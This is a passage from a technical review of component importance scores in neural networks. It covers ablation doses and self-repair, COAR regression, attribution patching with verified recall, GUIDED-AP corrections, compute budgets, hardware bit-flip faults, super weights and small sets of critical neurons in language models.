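An ordinary ablation sets a dose without the experimenter choosing it. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Mean ablation at 2 gives both statements a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and overshoots the partner's value. It gives the false statement a dose of +2, which makes the signal for "false" stronger than in the intact model. Doses also vary between pairs, because the same replacement value is a larger dose when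 the two activations are closer together.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later neuron, or other direction in a component's output, contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. They fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A direction with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. If the coefficient own is 1 and γ is −2, the direction contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 at a dose of 0. An ablation would show two units of repair, even though neither coefficient changed.

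Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range, and R² was between 0.65 and 0.91 in the four models. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect showed the same linear relationship, all with negative slopes.

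Slopes tended to be steeper for directions whose input weights better matched the vector the core wrote, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. However, this match predicted the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well, so it isn't specific to repair.

Gong and colleagues scaled down the three name movers step by step and measured the average loss from then removing a backup head. Their data fit the linear part of this account.

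| Share of the name movers' output removed | Loss from removing a backup |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

Each step adds 0.014 or 0.015, with no sign of a threshold. McGrath and colleagues likewise describe the effects in Chinchilla as approximately linear.

But a straight line doesn't prove that a component is an opponent. In Gong and colleagues' formula, the dormant backup b contributes 1 − q, which is also a straight line with a negative slope, so it would count as a counterweight even though it opposes nothing. A reserve differs from an opponent in its contribution in the intact network, which is zero for the reserve and negative for the opponent.

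By this criterion, there is evidence for opponents in the true-or-false task. As Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the core's signal, one Gemma neuron's contribution to the verdict rose from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9. The eight IOI backups differ because they already support the right answer in the intact model. The table shows the direct contributions that Gong and colleagues measured before and after removing the name movers.

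| Heads | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups gained 1.11, and the other heads, which had opposed the right answer on balance, gained 1.17. Each group supplied about half of the compensation, so both accounts describe part of what happens in this circuit. Some of the gain may come from normalisation, since each run used its own scale factor. When Gong and colleagues held the scale factors fixed, the backups kept 81% of the growth in their effects.

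Normalisation mattered even less in the true-or-false task, where it explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because swapping a neuron's value for its partner's doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, as removing a head usually does.

The dose account has been tested mainly on one task and at one token position. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 others may not hold for the rest of the network. The linear law holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and the response levels off beyond a full reversal. A dose requires a matched partner for each prompt, and the ordinary text in Rushing and Nanda's experiments has none. Uncontrolled doses might explain why self-repair looked noisy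 there, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't test this.

The two accounts have different consequences for screening. A score that ranks components by absolute effect could find a component that opposes the answer, because that component has an effect in the intact model. The score would miss a perfectly dormant reserve, which has no such effect. But some of the directions that responded to the core had almost no effect in the intact models, so single ablation would have missed these counterweights too.

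### Fitting scores to random joint ablations

Conditional co-ablation needs a primary set, but one can also look for scores that work for joint removals in general. Shah and colleagues do this with COAR, which stands for component attribution via regression. It disables many random sets of components, records the output each time and fits the additive scores that best predict the results:

output without C′ ≈ β + Σ wᵢ

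The sum covers all components i outside the removed set C′, and β is a constant. Linear regression fits β and the scores wᵢ by minimising the squared error. Each input has its own regression, and therefore its own score for each component.

If all four combinations in the opening example get equal weight, the regression assigns 0.55 to a and 0.45 to b, with β = 0.225. These scores equal the Shapley values, but the two generally differ when there are more than two components.

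| Removed | Output | Additive prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 1.225 |
| a | 0.9 | 0.675 |
| b | 1.0 | 0.775 |
| a and b | 0 | 0.225 |

Every prediction is off by 0.225, and no other additive scores would give a smaller total squared error. The scores also depend on how often components are missing. If each component is independently missing 5% of the time, the score for a is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.145 and the score for b is 0.045, both much closer to their single effects. But in a large network, removing 5% of the components leaves few with all their partners in place. For ResNet-50, each random set contains 1,136 filters.

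Shah and colleagues fitted scores for three image classifiers.

| Network | Components | Share removed | Runs per image | Runs per component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | 2.4 |

On new random sets, the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the actual outputs for ResNet-50 averaged 0.65 over images. Exact single ablation, the best of the four baselines, reached 0.34. The others were the weight version of attribution patching and two methods based on integrated gradients, neuron conductance and internal influence. Single ablation measures each filter's own effect exactly, so its low correlation shows that these effects don't add up well when more than a thousand filters are missing.

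For ResNet-18, COAR's correlation was 0.74 for sets the same size as those used in the regression. It fell to 0.70 with 12.5% of filters removed and to 0.68 with 15% removed, so the scores remained useful for somewhat larger sets.

These correlations are an imperfect test of additivity. A value of 0.65 means the scores explain about 42% of the variance between sets. The rest may come from interactions, but also from imprecise scores, since ResNet-50 had only 4.4 runs per fitted score. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so predictions could have the right pattern but be consistently too large or too small.

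COAR takes more computation than ablating each component individually. For ResNet-50, it used 100,000 runs per image, while individual ablation takes 22,720. Shah and colleagues report that COAR still beat the baselines with two to five times fewer runs, which is close to the number individual ablation needs. COAR can't replace attribution patching as a quick screen, but it predicts the effects of joint removals better than individual ablation does, with a similar or larger number of runs.

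The scores can also help choose small sets of components to remove. Shah and colleagues looked for filters in ResNet-50 with a much larger average score on images of chain-link fences than on other images. Removing eight of them cut accuracy on that class from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy, even though the scores came from networks with 1,136 filters missing.

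## Combining a cheap score with a limited number of measurements

An importance score that is too inaccurate to replace measurement can still make most measurements unnecessary. If the components with large effects rank near the top, measuring the top of the ranking is enough, and errors further down don't matter. A score used this way should be judged by how many measurements it saves and how much it might miss.

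### The cost of verified recall

Kramár and colleagues use a metric called the cost of verified recall, which is the number of forward passes needed to find the K components with the largest effects. Suppose the score ranks the five components with the largest effects 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 40th. Measuring components in ranked order finds four of them in 5 runs and the fifth in 40, while a perfect ranking would take 4 and 5 runs. The false positive in fourth place adds one run, while the false negative in 40th place adds another 34, and someone who stopped after 20 runs would miss that component.

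A few badly ranked components can therefore account for most of the compute, so Kramár and colleagues also measured the compute needed to find only 90% of the top components. They use this result as evidence that AtP* misses only a few. To compare methods across models, they divided the compute each method needed by what a perfect ranking would need, then averaged over K, giving small K more weight. By this measure, AtP* did worse than attribution patching with only the softmax correction, because GradDrop needs a backward pass per layer before the search starts. GradDrop still helped avoid false negatives, so it suits a user who wants nearly all the important components more than one who wants the top few.

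The alternatives that attribution patching beat don't use gradients. One of them, Blocks, patches fixed groups of components together, then tests each component in the groups with the largest effects. With 1,024 heads in 32 blocks of 32, measuring the blocks takes 32 runs. If three blocks have large effects, testing their heads takes another 96 runs, or 128 in total. But Blocks can miss a head with an effect of +1 if another head in the same block has an effect of −1, because the two can cancel out. A hierarchical version splits large blocks into smaller ones before testing single components.

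Another method, Subsampling, patches random sets of components, including each component with probability p. It estimates a component's effect as the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. Each run can use a new pair of prompts, so the method suits averages over many prompts. Whole layers may be too non-linear for gradient-based estimates. When patching each layer separately would also take too many runs, Kramár and colleagues suggest Blocks for a single pair of prompts and Subsampling for a larger collection of pairs.

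### A bound on what the score missed

Computing the cost of verified recall requires knowing which components truly have the largest effects. Nobody knows this in practice, so the metric is useful for comparing methods but not for deciding when to stop measuring. For that decision, Kramár and colleagues use random sets to put an upper limit on the effects of the components that AtP* ranked low.

The procedure sets aside the highest-scoring components (1,024 in the experiments) and applies Subsampling to the rest. For a given size θ, it tests for each remaining component whether the data rule out an effect of θ or more. The bound is the smallest θ ruled out for all of them. Because every test must succeed, the test with the weakest evidence sets the confidence level, and no adjustment for the number of components is necessary. In one Pythia-12B experiment with a large false negative, the bound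 settled near that component's true effect fairly early. In another experiment without one, the bound kept falling as the number of runs grew.

One patched set gives information about every component at once, which makes the bound cheap. The price is the assumption of additivity. If components interact only in pairs, the expected estimate for component c is

I(c) + p Σ σ(c, d)

where I(c) is its effect when patched alone and σ(c, d) is its interaction with another component d. In the earlier network whose output is the larger of two activations, b has no effect alone and an interaction of 0.9 with a. With p = 0.05, its expected estimate is 0.045, the same bias that COAR's regression showed. An overestimate like this only makes the bound too cautious.

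Interactions of the opposite sign are worse because they can cancel a component's own effect. If a component has an effect of 1 and its interactions add up to −20, the expected estimate at p = 0.05 is zero. More runs would tighten the bound around that wrong value. A smaller p reduces the bias, but each component then appears in fewer sets. The test also assumes roughly normal data, and Kramár and colleagues say that resampling the data might be more reliable. Even a correct bound covers only single effects, so it doesn't rule out dormant backups.

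### Correcting only the doubtful scores

Zhang and Wang use the extra computation only for scores that look unreliable. They compute the reliability score R, which compares the second-order term with the original estimate, and apply the second-order correction only where R exceeds a cut-off. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a cut-off of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the computation.

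That saving is doubtful for the one-step correction. R and the correction both depend on δᵀHδ, so computing R for a head also gives its correction. Zhang and Wang's time estimates for the connections in GPT-2 small seem to omit the time needed to compute R. Attribution patching took 1.6 seconds, and correcting every connection took 5.8. They estimate that correcting only the 7% of connections above a cut-off of 0.3 would take about 1.9 seconds, which is 1.6 plus 7% of the difference. Selection saves computation only when the next step takes more computation than R, as a five-step correction does.

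A cut-off of 0.3 also gave more modest results. It selected 7% of components in Pythia-410M and lowered the median error by 10%, compared with 15% and 24% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 19% and 30% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting every head in these models lowered the error by 72 to 90%, so the 97% result doesn't hold for other models, cut-offs and measures.

Zhang and Wang also tested R as a warning sign on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. At a cut-off of 0.3, R flagged 40% of the estimates, with a recall of 89% and a precision of 36%. The equivalent counts per 1,000 estimates are as follows:

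| | Bad | Acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 144 | 256 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 582 |

Nearly two thirds of the flags are false alarms, but the 18 missed estimates matter more, because nothing prompts a check.

Zhang and Wang report an overall ROC-AUC of only 0.70, but values above 0.97 within each of the upper three quartiles, whether they divided components by the size of the disturbance or by the size of the true effect. The lowest quartile contains tiny effects, where a negligible error can be a large share of the effect. If most bad estimates are in that quartile, they largely determine the overall figure. For example, if 80% of bad estimates are in the lowest quartile and outrank acceptable ones 63% of the time, while the other 20% do so 97% of the time, the overall AUC is 0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.70. The overall figure also compares components from different quartiles, which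 the subgroup figures do not.

When a score is used for screening, its failures on components with tiny effects do little harm. But a user can't sort components by true effect without measuring them, so only the quartiles by disturbance are available in advance.

R also seems to work better as a cut-off than as a ranking. The table implies that it flagged 89% of bad estimates and about 31% of acceptable ones. If the estimates within the flagged and unflagged groups were ordered randomly, the AUC would be 0.79. The reported AUC is 0.70, so R's ordering within the groups was worse than random.

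### Using measured errors to correct other scores

Measuring a component also shows how wrong its score was. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use these errors to correct the scores of unmeasured components. Their method, GUIDED-AP, described in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, relies on patterns they first illustrate in GPT-2, where four components accounted for 80% of the total error and a component's error on some prompts predicted its error on others. Errors on a single prompt also tended to share a sign.

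On a single prompt, the method corrects this shared error. In a layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B, it works as follows:

1. Score every neuron by attribution patching.
2. Divide the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their scores, and measure eight random neurons from each.
3. Take the median error of these 64 scores.
4. Measure the 192 remaining neurons with the largest scores.
5. Add the median error to the scores of all unmeasured neurons.

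Suppose the unmeasured errors are 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01, and the sample gives a median of 0.02. The shift subtracts 0.02 from each error, which reduces the sum of the absolute errors from 0.09 to 0.05. The sample has to represent ordinary neurons. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the highest-scoring neurons instead, the shift increased the total error in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

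The main baseline uses the same runtime to measure more of the highest-scoring neurons and applies no shift. GUIDED-AP's mean error was 17% lower than the baseline's on IOI, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on subject–verb agreement. The next table compares GUIDED-AP with other methods on 30 IOI prompts and gives error as a share of the summed measured effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
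| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Measuring the highest scores | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| AtP*, then measuring the highest scores | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| One-step correction of the highest scores | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Measuring every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting the 256 highest scores took seven times as long as measuring a similar number of neurons and left a larger error. At least in this setting, patching directly is the better way to check a doubtful score.

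The errors were already small, and both GUIDED-AP and the main comparison method found nearly all of the ten largest neurons. The shift therefore improves the estimates for the many neurons with small effects but hardly helps find the largest. Some of the shared error may also be numerical. Each measured effect is calculated by subtracting the same output of the intact model, so a rounding error in that output would shift all the effects equally. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final readout at higher precision, the reductions on the three tasks fell to between 10% and 23%.

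How much time the method saves depends on the accuracy required. On IOI, measuring down the list took 7.9 times as long as GUIDED-AP to reach an average error of 1%. On subject–verb agreement, measuring down the list reached that target with 32 measurements, in about a third of GUIDED-AP's time. On factual completion, GUIDED-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

### When the correction misleads

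GUIDED-AP instead estimates a separate correction for each component when there are many prompts. Zhang and colleagues took 1,600 measurements of attention heads on 50 calibration prompts. For each measured head, they averaged the errors and added that average to the head's average score on 100 new prompts, where they took no measurements. The table shows how this changed the error in the average effects.

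| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual completion | −75% | −79% |
| Subject–verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
| IOI | +5% | +52% |

On factual completion, measuring only 13% of the heads in Qwen3-8B and 18% in Qwen2.5-7B was enough for a large improvement. The reductions on subject–verb agreement were not statistically reliable, and the correction clearly made results worse on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B.

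A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. Corrections can fail this condition because of how the measurements are chosen. Zhang and colleagues measured the heads with the largest scores on each calibration prompt, so they measured most heads only on prompts where those heads scored high. Suppose a head's error is −0.5 on the tenth of prompts where it scores high and +0.1 on the rest. Its average error is 0.04, but the calibration measurements give −0.5, and subtracting 0.5 from the average score raises the error to 0.54. Measuring each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid this bias.

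Calibration errors can also be used to choose which heads to measure on later prompts. With 16 measurements per prompt and the computation for calibration spread over 10,000 prompts, this method lowered the error on IOI by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. On factual completion, where the heads with the highest scores already had the largest errors, it did worse in both models.

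Learning from earlier prompts is worthwhile only when an analysis covers many prompts. Where the correction of averages helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as it uses. For an analysis of 100 prompts, using the same computation for direct measurements was better in every setting. Most of the studies described so far use a few hundred prompts at most, so they would gain more from extra measurements.

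### Variation between prompts and settings

A ranking can also be wrong because the prompts are a small or unusual sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2025) studied this for EAP-IG, the gradient score for connections. It compared pairs of circuits for the same model and task using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuit error measures how badly a circuit reproduces the full model, and its relative variation is its standard deviation divided by its mean.

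| Model and task | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error | Relative variation of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.64 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.88 | 0.16 | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.74 | 0.18 | 10% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.89 | 0.01 | 40% |

For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.64 means that they share about 78% of their connections. On Greater-Than, the circuits for the base Llama model differed most but had almost the same error, so a stable error is not evidence that the same connections will be found again. The 40% for GPT-2 small is large only because its average error is close to zero.

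Results for single connections also varied across prompts. In GPT-2 small, gradient scores had a smaller mean and standard deviation than the effects of exact ablation, but a larger standard deviation relative to the mean. Gradient scores must therefore be averaged over more prompts than measured effects to reach the same relative precision. If the standard deviation is twice the mean, the standard error is 63% of the mean with 10 prompts and 20% with 100.

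Zhang and Wang found that 10 to 15 prompts were enough for a stable estimate of how much their correction reduces the error. But that estimate pools all the heads in a model, so it needs far fewer prompts than a stable score for any one head. When the prompts in GUIDED-AP's calibration data were split in half, the heads' average errors on the two halves had correlations between 0.57 and 0.81. This suggests that the errors are partly consistent across prompts, but that 25 or fewer prompts aren't enough to estimate them precisely.

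No fixed number of prompts is enough for every purpose. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components on IOI that respond only to a particular name. Averaging over more prompts makes such components look less important, even as the average becomes more precise. A practical check is to split the prompts in half, rank the components on each half and see whether the top of the list changes.

### A worked budget

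In a model with 1,024 attention heads, such as Llama-3.1-8B, patching every head on 100 pairs of prompts takes 102,400 runs. Scoring the heads with attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes per pair, or 400 in total. Patching the 50 highest-scoring heads on all pairs takes 5,000 runs, and patching a random 50 of the other 974 takes another 5,000. The total is 10,400, about a tenth of the runs needed to patch every head.

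The random heads test for false negatives without assuming additivity. Before measuring them, one has to decide what counts as large, for example an effect above that of the tenth-largest head found so far. If one of the 50 is large, the score has missed something, and the search should go further down the list. If none is, there may still be large heads among those not sampled. With M large heads among the 974, the probability that a random sample of n contains none is

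P = C(974 − M, n) / C(974, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For n = 50, P is 5.1% when M is 55 and 4.8% when M is 56. At 95% confidence, up to 55 large heads could therefore remain, more than the 50 measured from the top of the list. Larger samples reduce this number slowly.

| Random heads measured | Total runs | Share of full cost | Large heads that could remain |
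| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 10,400 | 10% | 55 |
| 100 | 15,400 | 15% | 27 |
| 200 | 25,400 | 25% | 12 |
| 382 | 43,600 | 43% | 5 |

Ruling out even a single large head at this confidence would require measuring 926 of the 974. A smaller random sample can show that the score didn't miss many large heads, but not that it missed none.

Measuring more heads on fewer prompts may be better. The 5,000 runs for the random sample could cover 250 heads on 20 pairs each, which would lower the limit from 55 to 10. The standard error of each head's average effect would be about 2.2 times as large, so heads close to the cut-off would need more pairs. This approach works well for finding heads with effects far above the cut-off, unless those effects vary so much between pairs that 20 pairs could miss them.

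## Faults, perturbations and attacks

Anyone who wants to protect a network needs to know which components can make it fail. Importance scores seem useful for shortlisting them, but the ablations described so far mostly show what happens on ordinary inputs when a component is missing. A hardware fault can also change a value at random, and an attacker can search for the most harmful change to a few components. Even if every component works exactly as trained, a network can fail on an adversarial input, which is altered on purpose to cause an error, or on an input unlike the training data.

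### Why removal need not predict the worst case

Suppose a component outputs the numbers 2 and 0, and changing them by d₁ and d₂ raises the loss by 3d₂ + d₂².

| Disturbance | Rise in loss |
| --- | --- |
| Removal (both numbers become 0) | 0 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on average | 0.01 |
| The worst change of length 0.1 | 0.31 |

Removal changes only the first number, which has no effect on the loss. Noise and the worst-case change also affect the second.

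For small changes, the gradient g and the Hessian H of the loss can be used to estimate how much the loss changes. The estimate for removal is −g · a, as before. Random noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each number has no first-order effect on average, so the expected change is about ½σ² Σ Hᵢᵢ. The worst change of length ε raises the loss by about ε‖g‖. The gradient norm is therefore the right first-order score for a small worst-case change, although it predicts the effect of removal poorly.

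Averaging over inputs also hides worst-case damage. Suppose disabling one component raises the loss by 10 on one prompt in a thousand and has no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 0.01, so it ranks below a component that raises the loss by 0.02 on every prompt, but an attacker who can choose the prompt would prefer to disable the first. An attacker may also change several components at once, and backup components make the combined damage hard to infer from the effect of disabling each component alone. More accurate scores can't overcome these limits, because even the exact average effect of removing each component would have them.

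### Random hardware faults

Computers store each weight as a row of bits, and a hardware fault can flip one of them. The table shows what a single flip does to a weight of 0.5 in the standard 32-bit floating-point format.

| Bit flipped | New value |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

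Only the third flip resembles a removal. The outcome also depends on the weight, since flipping the highest exponent bit of 3 gives almost zero. Fixed-point formats have no exponent, but *RAPID-DNN* (2026) reports that flips in their sign and high-order bits also generally do much more damage than flips in the lowest bit. A gradient score may estimate the effect of the first flip well, but multiplying a gradient by 10³⁸ gives a meaningless number.

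*TreeFI* (2026) uses the dependence on values to estimate failure rates from fewer simulated faults. It divides each layer's values into ranges within which a bit flip has similar effects, then samples from each range. On ResNet8, which is small enough to test activation faults exhaustively, its estimates were more accurate than those of earlier sampling methods. Across the models tested, it needed on average 44.9 times fewer simulated faults for activations and 11.2 times fewer for weights. These results don't validate an importance score, because *TreeFI* estimates failure rates and doesn't rank components for removal.

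Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, tested layer-wise relevance propagation, a score related to gradients, against simulated bit flips. The method passes credit backwards from the output, dividing each unit's credit among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In a ReLU network without biases, the simplest version equals activation times gradient. Soroush and colleagues used different versions for different types of layer.

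One study flipped bits in weights chosen by relevance, by size or at random, using AlexNet on handwritten digits and VGG16 on CIFAR-10. In both networks, flips in high-relevance weights did the most damage, followed by flips in large weights and then in random ones. The study compared groups of weights and didn't include the effects of single flips, so it can't show how many dangerous weights the relevance score missed.

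The type of fault also limits the result. The published procedure flips the second-highest exponent bit, which Soroush and colleagues describe as a significant perturbation. In the standard format, this flip divides any weight with a magnitude between about 10⁻¹⁹ and 2 by 2⁶⁴, which reduces it almost to zero. Few weights in these networks are likely to fall outside that range, so the experiment is close to ablating weights by setting them to zero. It provides little evidence about faults that make a weight very large.

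Soroush and colleagues then protected the top 1% of weights by storing three copies of each and using the majority value. AlexNet's accuracy fell by at most 2% when they chose the weights by relevance, but dropped below 30% when they chose them by size. This comparison may favour relevance, because the procedure injects faults only into the weights with the highest relevance. If they tested both choices with these faults, choosing by relevance protected every weight that could fail.

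*SPINE* (2026) describes Aspis, a method that uses a Taylor-based score to choose which weights to protect. The paper criticises earlier studies for testing faults in isolation, without modelling how they accumulate over time. Accumulated faults raise the same problem as joint ablation.

Some older methods estimate vulnerability without gradients. *HarDNN* (2020) investigated ways to estimate the vulnerability of feature maps in convolutional networks, both with and without fault injection. *Thales* (2022) derived fault probabilities from an analysis of the hardware, and these probabilities matched detailed hardware simulations well. The simulations of individual layers covered 332,000 randomly sampled fault sites.

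Even a perfect ranking of weights would not account for some hardware failures. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) explains that simulated bit flips in weights can't reproduce a fault in the processor's program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. Tests with random faults also reveal little about the effects of deliberate ones. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) tests only random faults, but cites an attack that cut accuracy by up to 99% with a limited number of bit flips.

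### Single weights with extreme influence

In some language models, removing one particular weight destroys the model's ability to write. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls such weights super weights and compares removing one from Llama-7B with removing the other 7,000 largest weights.

| Change to Llama-7B | Mean accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
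| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, its large activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 weights are larger than the super weight, so size alone would not have identified it. Yu and colleagues found it through the very large activation it produces, which appears in an early layer and persists through the residual stream. Restoring only that activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Removing it made the model much more likely to predict common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

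Removing the super weight from Llama-7B damages its output on ordinary text, so the weight's average removal effect is large. Removing each weight in turn would therefore find it, but would take billions of runs. Yu and colleagues compared the super weight only with other large weights, so it remains unknown whether Llama-7B also has critical weights of ordinary size.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on ten models. For five models they used published locations of super weights, and for the other five they removed the two largest weights in the output matrices of the MLP layers. The table shows all five models from the first group and two from the second.

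| Model | Weights removed | Chosen by | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Published location | 13.09 to 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | Published location | 9.59 to 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | Published location | 9.48 to 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Published location | 8.08 to infinity |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | Published location | 7.44 to infinity |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | Size | 11.96 to 11.96 |
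| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | Size | 12.21 to 12.21 |

Removing the largest weights had no measurable effect in the other three models either. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so again a weight's size is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse doesn't occur in all language models, but their results don't establish this, because they didn't search the second group for the large activations that reveal super weights.

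The measured damage also depends on the metric. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but its accuracy on a four-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Apparently, a model that can no longer write coherent text can still judge which of four given answers is most likely.

A super weight's function can also be replaced. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* reproduced the collapse caused by removing a super weight in OLMo-1B, then trained a small patch that recovered about 93% of the lost performance. The patch didn't relearn the missing weight, so that weight was necessary only while the rest of the network stayed fixed.

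### Small sets of critical neurons

Some networks still work after losing any one of a few neurons but fail when they lose all of them. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for such sets in 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They scored neurons by how much their activations changed when noise was added to the input, then set them to zero in order of score until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Most of the critical "neurons" were single coordinates of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream.

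The sets they found contained between 3 and 45 neurons. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for five models.

| Model | Neurons masked | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.86 | 22,100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

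The abstract reports a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude for a 72-billion-parameter model, but in the results that figure is for Gemma-7B. The larger model's rise was about 2,200-fold, which is still a collapse. All three larger models in the table scored zero on seven benchmarks after masking. Guessing would score above zero on the multiple-choice benchmarks, so the models were no longer producing answers in a usable form.

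As a control, Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 random neurons in those three models, and perplexity, averaged over ten trials, rose only gradually. Masking the neurons with the largest activations did moderate damage, and masking those with the largest gradients did little, so neither ranking found the critical sets. They didn't test activation times gradient, so these results are weak evidence against attribution patching.

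For two smaller models, they masked every combination of the four critical neurons they had found.

| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In the 1B model, masking the four neurons one at a time raises the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by a total of 0.09, while masking them together raises it by 11.4, about 126 times as much. In the 3B model, the ratio is about 312. These effects are much further from additive than those of the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small, where the ratio was 1.9.

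These tests cover every subset of the four neurons, but Qin and colleagues didn't compare their ranking with the effects of removing every neuron in the network one at a time. It is therefore unknown whether the four would have ranked high by their individual effects, or whether a different set of three or fewer would also cause a collapse. The larger sets may also include neurons that contribute nothing, because the search adds neurons in ranked order and never drops any.

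In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) looked for critical neurons in two models that describe images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation size by its gradient size raised to a power α. They set α to 1 for InstructBLIP but to 0 for LLaVA, so LLaVA's ranking used activation size alone. They searched the outputs of the MLP layers and their hidden neurons separately.

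| Model | MLP outputs masked | Hidden neurons masked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA | 4 | 5 |
| InstructBLIP | 1,000–14,400 | 1,200–10,600 |

Masking four outputs in LLaVA raised perplexity from between 2 and 3 to more than 10,000 in every category of object. Masking outputs in InstructBLIP raised it from about 2 to between 900 and 10,800 across ten categories, each tested on 100 images. Lu and colleagues say that masking the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect in repeated trials, but they give no figures. They didn't remove each neuron in turn, and they acknowledge that their sets of neurons may not be the smallest possible.

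Both models collapsed suddenly, although the quality of their text declined first. As Lu and colleagues masked LLaVA's hidden neurons one by one, a measure of how well its descriptions matched the images fell from 31 to 21, while perplexity barely changed. Masking the fifth neuron then caused a complete breakdown, which would have been hard to predict from perplexity alone.

Masking the parts that process images caused a different failure. In LLaVA, Lu and colleagues had to mask 17 to 30% of the neurons in the image encoder before the descriptions stopped matching the images, and perplexity stayed low. In InstructBLIP, masking 0.3 to 1.6% of the neurons in the module that connects images to text was enough. An importance score based on perplexity would probably have ranked these neurons low, even though the model describes the wrong things without them.

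### Importance on changed inputs

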